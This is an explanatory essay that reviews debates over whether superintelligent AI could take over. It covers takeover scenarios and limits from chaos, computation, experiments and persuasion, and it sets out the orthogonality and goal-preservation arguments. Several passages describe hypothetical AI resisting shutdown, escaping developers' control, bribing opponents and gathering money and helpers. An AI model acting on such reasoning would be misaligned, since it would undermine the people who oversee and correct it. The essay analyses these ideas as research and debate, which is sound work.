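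The writer Scott Alexander objected that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing pushed them towards the best possible forecasting, so there is no reason to think we are near the limit of forecasting ability. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, including AI, and not because of our biology, so better AI could improve both sides of the comparison. Their reply is fair as long as people can use the new tools effectively. If the best forecasts came from an AI whose reasoning nobody could follow, people might just be approving its answers.

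They also doubt that any lead would last. In a May 2026 essay they wrote that the core techniques for building AI are well known and that adversaries, especially nation states, can match the best systems within months. Catching up that quickly would make a decisive advantage unlikely if progress is gradual, but it would offer little protection if capabilities were doubling every month.

In that essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge an important exception to their view that AI will spread slowly. Companies have to redesign jobs, train staff and satisfy regulators before they can make full use of a new system, but an attacker can skip all of this. They therefore say that the danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

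### Copies, speed and coordination

If intelligence is separate from power, machines might also have other sources of power. *Superintelligence 5* explains that Bostrom's collective superintelligence can improve by adding more minds or organizing them better, and that it does best at work that can be split into parts. If one AI can't do the work of the hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project, perhaps a hundred thousand copies can. If each copy also ran ten times as fast as a person, they would do a million person-years of work in a year.

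Copies might also coordinate better than people, because they could share the same goals and exchange information almost instantly, whereas a human organization spends much of its time on meetings and disputes. A response to Kapoor and Narayanan from the technology publisher O'Reilly notes that someone who unfairly rejected job applicants used to have to reject them one at a time, but a machine can make such decisions in enormous numbers. This kind of power doesn't depend on making any one decision more intelligently than a person would.

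These replies answer Grace's argument about individuals and societies, but copies of an AI would still need other inputs. Most people on the Manhattan Project built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and a hundred thousand programs could not have replaced them without machines to operate. The copies would also need to run on chips that somebody owns. Copying is most powerful when the work is done entirely on computers, as in hacking, fraud and much of AI research.

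Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the original view in its strongest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They treat intelligence as the ability to predict events and steer them towards a chosen outcome, so a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways around its lack of money, hands and legal rights. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI escapes its developers' control and acquires money, computers and human helpers over the internet. They do not claim to know how a real takeover would happen. They compare it to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can't predict the moves but can be confident you will lose.

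The chess comparison is a good answer to anyone who says a takeover is impossible because they can't think of a way to do it. But both players in chess start with the same pieces. Greater skill can make up for a large disadvantage, since a strong program can beat many amateurs without its queen, but no program could win with only a king. Whether an AI could overcome its disadvantages depends on its starting resources, how quickly it could add to them, and how much the difficulty of prediction and the need for experiments would limit even an excellent planner.

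People may also give AI systems those resources voluntarily. A company that wants an AI to run its purchasing has to let it spend money, and one that wants an AI to maintain its servers has to give it the passwords. Grace imagines AI systems that have no property or vote but are persuasive enough that people might give them power anyway. If people gave enough systems enough access, some routes to a takeover would not require superintelligence.

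## The objection that superintelligence is treated as magic

Some accounts of an AI takeover don't explain how the machine gets people to hand over passwords and money. In his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski quotes one by Nick Bostrom, in which a machine waits until "nanofactories producing nerve gas or target-seeking mosquito-like missiles" spring up from every square metre of the globe. The passage offers only the machine's enormous intelligence to explain who built the first factory, where the raw materials came from and how the machine learned to design such a thing.

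Critics complain that superintelligence works like magic in such stories. More exactly, they object to any argument that goes from "this machine is far smarter than we are" to "this machine can do X" without explaining how it would do X. They may mean any of three things:

1. The word "intelligence" explains nothing. Calling a machine superintelligent only restates the claim that it can do X.
2. Intelligence has ceilings, and X may be beyond any mind, however clever.
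3. The task needs something other than intelligence, such as materials, data or time, and more cleverness would not supply it.

Defenders can answer the complaint about the word "superintelligence" by defining it, but a definition doesn't address the objection that some tasks are impossible and others require physical resources such as a factory.

### Whether the word explains anything

Saying that an AI could escape because it is superintelligent explains nothing if "superintelligent" only means "able to do things like escape". Molière mocked doctors who similarly explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

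Venkatesh Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022) lists "general intelligence" as a "pseudo-trait", along with sentience, consciousness, intentionality and self-awareness. Rao thinks these words point to something real, but so vaguely that most arguments about AI that use them are nonsense, even if they read well. He objects, for example, when people see that a Go program looks further ahead than they can and conclude that more of the same ability leads to a general quality called superintelligence. A printed bus schedule arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead, he says, so by the same reasoning anyone who can't memorize it would have to call it smarter than they are.

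The bus schedule is a good answer to people who infer a general ability from one impressive number, but it works poorly against explicit definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure, for example, counts success in many environments, and a timetable would score almost nothing on it because it can't respond when a bridge closes.

Cegłowski objects that the meaning of "general intelligence" shifts among human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of people, command of language and accurate prediction. A story can therefore begin with a machine that excels at designing AI and end with one that excels at talking its way past guards, and the reader may not notice the change.

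He also doubts that a clever mind can always understand or steer a simpler one. He says Stephen Hawking could have spent his career studying cats and still been unable to talk one into a carrier. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to clear emus off farmland. These examples show that the more intelligent side can lose a particular contest, but not that less intelligent animals are safe from us. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon without any deep understanding of how pigeons think.

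The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the way Bostrom connects intelligence with power. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he writes that the machine in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* seems able to do almost anything "just by virtue of its superintelligence", including outwitting eight billion people united against it. Davis also uses Bostrom's comparison between humans and other apes against him. He argues that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no spectacular gain in power. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

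*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, replies that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite or produce omnipotence. This fairly corrects Davis's wording, but it does not explain how a superintelligence would achieve what Bostrom predicts. For example, Davis quotes Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate the risk from supervolcanoes, if only by settling people in space. The prediction includes a method but not the rockets, money or years it would take.

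### Whether the ceilings are near

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that the fear of a superhuman AI takeover depends on five assumptions that lack evidence: that AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate, that it will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours, that engineers can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

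Kelly argues that physical quantities such as speed are finite, so intelligence probably is too, and the maximum could be just above us or even at our level. His argument, like Chalmers's, depends on whether the limit is near, and finiteness alone doesn't show that it is. Cegłowski, who thinks the case for a takeover is silly, disagrees with Kelly about limits. Someone who had seen only animals might think that nothing could outrun a cheetah, he says, but a motorcycle can. He thinks nobody knows whether the smartest possible mind would be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart.

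Limits on particular tasks are more useful, because people can work out what they rule out.

### How chaos limits prediction

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) look for tasks so hard that no mind could do them well. They find some in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. They were writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

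In Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), the example is a simplified pinball table with no friction and no slope. Three round disks stand in a triangle, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and at least a distance $L$ of 5 cm from the others. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Suppose that the player's estimate of the ball's path is wrong by a tiny distance $d$. The error grows in three steps:

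1. The ball hits the first disk at a slightly different point from the one the player expected. Because the disk is curved, its surface there faces a direction that differs by an angle of at least $d/R$.
2. The bounce doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least $2d/R$.
3. By the time the ball has travelled the distance $L$ to the next disk, it is off course by at least $2Ld/R$. With these measurements, that is $5d$.

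Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. If the player starts with an error the size of an atom, it grows like this:

| Bounces | Error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 3 | 0.0000125 mm |
| 6 | 0.0016 mm |
| 9 | 0.2 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces, the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Starting with a smaller error wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain when its position is more certain.

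More precise measurement improves prediction surprisingly little. A player who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path only until the fourth bounce, and a machine that measures a million times more precisely can predict it only until the twelfth.

Other systems have similar limits. Heninger and Johnson report that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about 10 days. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) reports that errors typically grow in less than a second in the chaotic parts of the brain. Even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would soon stop matching the original in those parts.

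Chaos rules out some scenarios. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI's remark changes its operator's tone of voice to the next person he meets, starting a chain of events that ends with nanofactories. No mind could plan such a chain. Chaos also makes it much harder to manipulate someone by simulating their brain and testing messages until one works. But it doesn't rule out plans that need only averages or short-term forecasts. For example, a fraudster who writes to a million people doesn't have to know which of them will reply. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) also rejects as clearly false the idea that nobody can predict human behaviour at all.

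Heninger concludes that the limit on prediction also limits skill. Several readers accepted his calculation but rejected this conclusion. In a comment on the pinball article at the online forum LessWrong, one pointed out that professional players can keep a ball going for days. Heninger himself explains that they catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, so they mostly avoid the part of the table where its path is unpredictable.

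The same commenter argued that fast control can replace accurate prediction. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast control systems hold it in place by correcting it over and over. Davis had written that running a machine ten times faster only saves time. That is true of proving a theorem, but not of balancing a broom on your hand, which a slow controller can't do however long it has. The commenter added that a player who cared only about the score could use a magnet, open the back of the machine or pay a professional.

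Another reply, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet humans make plans that work in the same chaotic world. The important question is how much predictable structure people have not yet found, and we can't learn that from chaos theory.

These replies are right that a plan can work without long-range prediction, but steering a chaotic system requires constant measurement and correction. AI Impacts notes that controlling the weather would require adjusting the methods every day. An AI steering such a system would need sensors, a way to act and continued access to both, so it couldn't rely on one clever sentence. That ongoing activity would give people chances to notice the AI and cut it off.

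Chaos may also make extra intelligence less useful. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that high intelligence helps more with short-term goals than with long-term ones. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence over long periods. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because intelligence still brings some advantage in chaotic conditions and people do badly at many tasks that are not chaotic.

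### Problems that are too expensive to compute

Some problems have exact answers that would take too long to find. For example, an encryption key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values. A machine that tests a billion billion keys a second would get through every 60-bit key in about a second, but 100-bit keys would take 40,000 years and 128-bit keys about ten trillion years. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more bits in the same time.

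This limit is less certain than the one in pinball. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. A superintelligence might find a shortcut, although most computer scientists expect that no general one exists.

If they are right, an AI could not break good encryption by trying every key, or find the perfect plan for any large operation. It could still steal a key from the computer that stores it, find a mistake in the software or trick an employee. Often it would not need a perfect answer. Delivery companies save money with routes that are close to the shortest, and Go programs beat the best players after examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. The commenter on the pinball article warned against using the hardest cases of NP problems to argue that AI can't be dangerous.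 The warning is fair because an attacker can choose easier cases.

### Knowledge that takes experiments

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. If physicists became 1,000 times smarter but had no particle collider, he says, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about existing research, because it doesn't contain enough data. New experiments take time, and a cell's metabolism runs at the same speed however smart the scientist is. Simulations help to pick out the best ideas, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, so scientists still have to check them against reality.

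This is the same problem of fixed inputs as in the shipyard example, but here the inputs are data and waiting time. Cegłowski makes a similar point about equipment when he says that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known reply to this objection. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, and people work out that the changes are a message in binary code. The best minds on Earth spend years on each fragment. Yudkowsky reviewed Rational Animations' animated version, also called *That Alien Message* (2024). According to an EA Forum summary, its senders turn out to be less intelligent beings who are running a simulation with humanity inside. Over millions of years of their own time, the humans study the senders, exploit flaws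 in their systems and escape. The humans represent an AI that is more intelligent than the people running it.

Yudkowsky argues that people use evidence very inefficiently. According to a LessWrong summary of his story, a large team of good enough thinkers could discover something like Galileo's law of gravity from one or two frames of a picture. If so, an AI would need far fewer experiments than we do.

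Even a superintelligence would need evidence to work out the laws of physics. Two snapshots of a falling apple show how far it fell between them, which is consistent with a steady speed. It takes a third to show that the apple is speeding up, and a fourth to check that it does so at a constant rate. Other clues, such as a sagging branch, could help a clever observer guess, but no amount of thinking can choose between two theories that predict the same pictures. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" also gives its humans much besides intelligence, including faulty alien equipment and millions of years. The story supplies the kind of explanation that critics say is missing, though Yudkowsky could make the aliens as careless as the plot required.

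One of the LessWrong commenters pointed out that people had designed an mRNA vaccine in two days, although testing, manufacturing and approving it took a year or more. He thought it rash to bet that no intelligence could design a self-replicating virus. Another replied that an AI couldn't make a virus that killed everyone without a lot of laboratory work. The two-day design also depended on years of earlier experiments.

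The need for experiments makes it implausible that an AI would invent a cure or a weapon overnight when existing data don't show whether it would work. An AI could still build on published results, or pay laboratories to run experiments over many months. Software experiments may take only seconds, so the need for experiments does little to prevent hacking.

### Abilities that look impossible from outside

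Defenders of the standard argument add that people are bad at judging what is possible. A Japanese laboratory built a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors. It uses a high-speed camera to see which shape the person's hand is making and responds in time, though it seems to read its opponent's mind. The same kind of camera could let a machine predict a coin toss, and some people have learned to predict roulette wheels. Spectators would have been wrong to call these things impossible because they couldn't imagine how they worked.

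Failing to think of a method is therefore some evidence that there isn't one, but weak evidence. Inventors also failed for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, in that case because a law of physics rules it out. In each of the successful cases, someone could explain the method afterwards without mentioning general intelligence.

### Persuasion as a test case

Many takeover stories rely on a machine that can talk people into anything, and critics often find this the most magical part. There is now good evidence about a more modest ability to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

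In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Their partner was either a human or one of several AI models, and the researchers did not tell them which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Other people had a neutral chat about something else, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points. The human persuaders did less well:

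| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by about four points. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

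The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also investigated why the AI was more persuasive. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the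 amount of information it can deliver, though the researchers can't say exactly why more claims persuade people.

The experiments show that AI can be superhuman at persuasion in the ordinary sense of beating skilled people at the same task, but not that it can persuade anyone of anything. Of the people who opposed the policy they discussed with an AI, 48 per cent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. About half of the AI's group did not change sides, even though they were asked only for their opinion. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also very different from letting a machine out of a secure laboratory, and it hardly tests Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

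The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so persuasion might work differently face to face or between friends. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. The experiments also don't establish a limit on how persuasive AI can be, because nobody tested whether many conversations with the same person would have a larger effect, and later models could be more persuasive.

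The number of people an AI can talk to could matter more than how persuasive it is. Human canvassers would need a total of about 29,000 eight-hour days to hold fourteen-minute conversations with a million people, while an AI with enough chips and willing listeners could hold all those conversations at once.

### Mechanism, inputs and time

Anyone who claims that an AI could do something can be more specific by naming the mechanism, the inputs it needs besides intelligence, and the time it would take. Here are the answers for some of the cases above:

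| Claim | Mechanism | Inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One remark to an operator leads to nanofactories | A long chain of predicted reactions, which chaos breaks | Impossibly exact knowledge of many people | No amount is enough |
| An AI guesses a 128-bit encryption key | Trying every key | A billion billion guesses a second | About ten trillion years |
| An AI shifts opinion before a close vote | Fast conversations full of factual claims | Accounts, chips and many willing listeners | Days or weeks, close to the vote |
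| An AI develops a new drug | Design from published data, followed by tests | Laboratories, staff and patients | Probably years |

Yudkowsky and Soares's chess comparison suggests that the machine would use a mechanism we can't name. That may be true, but it justifies giving the scenario some probability, not treating it as the expected outcome. Critics who say "it could never do that" have to meet the same standard. They need to name a limit or a missing input, and if it's an input, give a reason to think the AI couldn't get it from people willing to supply it.

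## Whether the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

A machine that could gain power would threaten people only if its goals conflicted with theirs. To show that they could conflict, the standard argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, that a machine with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that this thesis holds only for a narrower kind of intelligence than the kind that would put a machine beyond human control. If so, the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through the argument, and the conclusion doesn't follow. The same fault occurs in "feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark", where each premise is true only because "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second.

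### The argument with subscripts

The kind of intelligence that people have is "general" in Müller and Cannon's sense. It includes thinking about which goals to have, and a superintelligence would have more of it. Instrumental intelligence is only skill at reaching goals that are already fixed. Marking the two kinds with a *g* and an *i*, they read the argument like this:

1. An AI with superhuman intelligence$_g$ is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
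2. Any level of intelligence$_i$ can go with any goal.
3. So an AI with superhuman intelligence$_{g,i}$ poses a risk of human extinction.

They think that both premises are true when read this way but that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the orthogonality thesis then doesn't apply to the goals of a generally intelligent machine.

Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would still be true only of the instrumental part. Similarly, a fast typist can hold any opinion about the French Revolution, and most historians can type, but it doesn't follow that a good historian could hold any opinion about it.

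The instrumental reading comes from Bostrom's definition of intelligence and from the standard theory of rational choice. In that theory, an agent assigns each outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a Go program values a win at 1 and a loss at 0. If it has a 60 per cent chance of winning by honest play and a 95 per cent chance by bribing its opponent, it will offer the bribe. The program can revise those percentages as it learns more, but the calculation takes the value of a win as given. The mathematics also allows an agent to revise its values, though decision theorists have paid very little attention to this possibility.

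### If both premises mean general intelligence

If the risk argument uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis becomes a problem. Müller and Cannon point out that a person raised to count grains of sand could one day wonder what the point was and take up something else. People weigh their goals against each other and sometimes change them for moral reasons. A superintelligence would surpass us in virtually every domain, so it should be able to do this too.

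A defender could say that such a machine couldn't reflect on its goals, that it could but wouldn't, that it would reflect but never change them, or that it would change them but not act on the change. Müller and Cannon think that any of these answers would need "very substantial new arguments", since people sometimes do reflect, change their goals and act accordingly.

The evidence from people shows that a generally intelligent agent can revise its goals. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which says only that an agent doesn't have to end up with any particular goals. Generally intelligent people have devoted their lives to proving a theorem, to reaching nirvana and to exterminating other peoples. Many of them thought hard about what they were doing and still wanted very different things.

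### If both premises mean instrumental intelligence

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the claim about losing control becomes the doubtful one. Programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go better than any human, and they threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about anything outside the game, including what the pieces look like.

In 2014, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined how a chess computer could become dangerous. The computer works out that it would play better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and a guarantee of its own survival. It might then study its opponents' psychology to weaken their play, or decide that killing everyone is the safest way to keep winning.

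Müller and Cannon notice that the computer can have these ideas only by looking beyond chess moves. They use "frame" for whatever an agent treats as relevant to its problem, and they consider the ability to move between narrow and wide frames an important part of general intelligence. An adult playing chess against a small child may widen the frame and let the child win, because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. The adult might also stop playing because something more important has come up.

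They also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battlefield changes, and she may decide to lose one battle to win the war. Calling both "problem solvers" hides this difference.

If a machine with merely instrumental intelligence can't widen its frame, it stays at the chessboard and is harmless. If it can widen the frame far enough to think about power stations and human opponents, Müller and Cannon ask why it should stop just before it wonders whether chess matters. They make the question concrete with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and massively improved version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. They list four thoughts that the standard argument allows it to have and ten that it does not. Here are the four, with six of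 the ten:

| Thoughts it can have | Thoughts it can't have |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | It is more honourable to win by playing well |
| I can't win if someone turns me off | I am responsible for what I do |
| The more of the world I control, the better my chances | Controlling the world could cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing all humans would help me win | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal |
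| | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |
| | Some goals are better than others |

The line between the two senses seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon. They suspect that ideas of intelligence lie on a continuum, from strictly instrumental reasoning to unlimited consideration of goals, and that no idea on it is both general enough to make an AI dangerous and narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection.

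They consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, which they say people who warn about AI have neither stated openly nor justified. The other is that an agent could recognise the right thing to do without wanting to do it. They think this second assumption raises serious questions, and that anyone who made it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that there is, as yet, no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They still expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly, and they admit that they may have made a mistake.

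### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström had defended the standard argument in earlier books and papers. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He goes through the four things that a defender could say about a superintelligence and its goals:

1. *It can't reflect on its goals.* He rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that we can.
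2. *It can reflect on them but doesn't.* It would constantly reflect on its intermediate goals, since choosing these well is a large part of being intelligent. Whether it would also question its final goal is uncertain. People seem to benefit from stepping back and looking at their lives from outside, and a superintelligence might do so even more, but the answer may depend on how its developers designed it.
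3. *It reflects on them but never changes them.* He thinks this is nearly right.
4. *It changes them but doesn't act on the change.* He rejects this as well, because what we mean by an AI's goals is whatever it acts to achieve.

His case for the third answer is the usual argument that agents protect their goals. An AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might be prompted to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The only standard it has for comparing the two is its present goal, so it asks which choice would lead to more paperclips. Because it would soon stop making them if it switched, it keeps its present goal, however clearly it understands the alternative.

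Dung makes a similar reply in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), with a more familiar example. A football player who wants his team to win has a reason to avoid any change of heart that might lead him to join the other side. He could easily imagine supporting the opponents, but doing so wouldn't help his team.

An agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by giving that goal up. Häggström imagines an AI that makes paperclips and a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems and can read the paperclip maker's source code. The stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts its goal. If the paperclip maker does so, the stronger AI promises to build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees to rewrite itself because the deal would result in more paperclips.

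The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond its goal and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes part of the theory he was defending, that an agent can have a fixed final goal. The theory would fail if there were objective moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent discovered and obeyed. He is sceptical of that but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk without bringing it near zero.

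A suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong allows for positions between the orthogonality thesis and its opposite. An AI's goal might change as the AI reflects, until it becomes stable. On the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal could be stable, while on the opposite view only one could. There might instead be a moderate number of stable goals, in which case developers would need to start the AI with a goal close to a good stable one.

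### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström responds to the list of thoughts by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also come to accept it. Every thought on the list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since people can consider all of them. They need not all be strongly accessible, because an intelligent agent should reject falsehoods. For example, anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but more intelligence makes people less likely to believe it.

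On his account, the machine could reject "killing all humans is bad" for the same reason. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, then the sentence is false. This argument depends on giving "bad" a meaning most people would not recognise. A machine that had read our books would know what we mean by the word, and could agree that killing everyone is bad in our sense while caring only about Go.

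The distinction works better once we separate the facts on the list from the values. "Controlling the world could cause suffering" is a prediction, and a machine planning to take over would need to make it, because people who suffer tend to fight back. It would also need to know another of the ten, that stabbing someone hurts them. A machine without such knowledge would be rather bad at taking over, so the standard argument has to assume that the machine could have this knowledge without it changing what the machine wanted.

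Dung's central reply is that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from the ability to reason about morality. A superintelligence might therefore be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them.

Häggström suggests that people change their goals because we don't know clearly what we want, so we try out one purpose after another and are easily influenced. He compares the single-minded machine to a heroin addict who is quite certain about what he wants and robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. Food is an imperfect example, since hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause, though they presumably stay hungry. Dung also allows that people and machines may simply differ.

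### Objections from readers

When Cannon posted the paper on an online forum and invited readers to find mistakes in it, one reader tried to show how the world would look to an agent that cared only about Go. In the reader's scenario, you become certain that everyone you know is in a secret prison and that you are living in a simulation full of unconscious characters, with one Go board. If White wins the game, all the real people go free, but if Black wins, their captors will torture them forever.

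You would happily bribe the character playing Black, and you would make sure nobody turned you off. If one of the characters told you that winning by good play was more honourable, or that some things mattered more than Go, you would understand and ignore them, without being any less intelligent. The story shows that an agent can understand all fourteen thoughts and still act on only the first four. It doesn't show that a machine could care about Go itself in the same way, because the story depends on our concern for the prisoners.

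Another reader offered AIXI-tl as a superintelligence whose goals never become unstable. AIXI-tl is a version of AIXI with limits on its running time and the length of its programs. AIXI itself gets the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Müller and Cannon had already noted in the paper that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their goals. If so, AIXI-tl can't be an example of an agent that reasons about its goals and keeps them.

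Other readers accepted that a machine might reflect on its goals but doubted that this would help us. A person who is skilled at shifting perspectives can use that skill to defend what they already believe, as a lawyer does for a client. The machine might also reflect too late, destroying all life and concluding only thirty million years later that Go doesn't matter. Even if reflection changed its goals soon, the new ones might be no better for us.

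Müller and Cannon assumed that the results of reflection would not be random, but acknowledged that they had no theory of how an agent should judge its goals. They also accepted that their first premise might be too strong, because they had written that a superintelligence *would* be out of human control, whereas most people who worry about the risk claim only that it *could* be.

### Whether agents have to protect their goals

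Häggström's reply depends on the claim that an agent usually has reason to keep its final goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to do so. They accept that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely. But they argue that dropping a goal never involves failing to take the means to a goal the agent has, because by the time the failure would occur, the agent no longer has that goal.

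A critic tested the timing argument with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose all interest in it overnight. She paints on Monday, doesn't press the button, and does something else on Tuesday. On Monday she had the goal and worked towards it, and by Tuesday she no longer had it, so on the timing argument she was never irrational. The critic replied that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that her choice would prevent it.

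Some of the disagreement comes from two ways of adding up the future. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world on day $t$. An agent could maximize either of these totals:

$$\sum_t V_{\text{now}}(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

On the left, the agent values every future day by the goal it has now. On the right, it values each day by the goal it will have on that day. Take a machine that makes ten paperclips a day for ten days and can change its goal after the first day:

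| What the machine does | Total by its present goal | Total by the goal it has each day |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps making paperclips | 100 | 100 |
| Switches to baking ten cakes a day | 10 | 100 |
| Switches to counting 1,000 specks of dust a day | 10 | 9,010 |

A machine that judges future outcomes by its present goal will resist any change to that goal. A machine that judges them by whatever goal it will have at the time doesn't mind switching to making cakes, and it has a strong reason to switch to making dust, which is easier. In a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan said the paper doesn't claim that agents would want to change their goals, only that an agent could ignore the failure of a goal in a future where it no longer has that goal.

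This is a good objection to the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals, but it is less reassuring about the machines that companies will actually build. An assistant that abandoned a three-week project whenever its interests changed would be useless, so developers have a reason to build systems that judge the future by their present aims. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also gives the older view some support. Using decision theory, Gallow finds that even if an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality produces a bias towards preserving them, which makes goal protection more likely but not certain.

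### Two different skills

The dispute is about whether noticing that someone could switch you off is the same skill as asking whether your goal is worth having. To notice the danger, AlphaGo+++ has to know that it runs on a computer, that people can turn computers off, and that a computer that is off makes no moves. It then only has to connect these facts to a goal it already has.

A Go-playing machine could also consider whether winning at Go is worth anything, but it would need a standard to answer. If the standard is the number of games it wins, the answer is yes. To use another standard, such as how much people suffer, the machine would have to care about that already or come to care about it by some route other than planning how to win. A wider frame gives it more facts and methods, but not a new standard.

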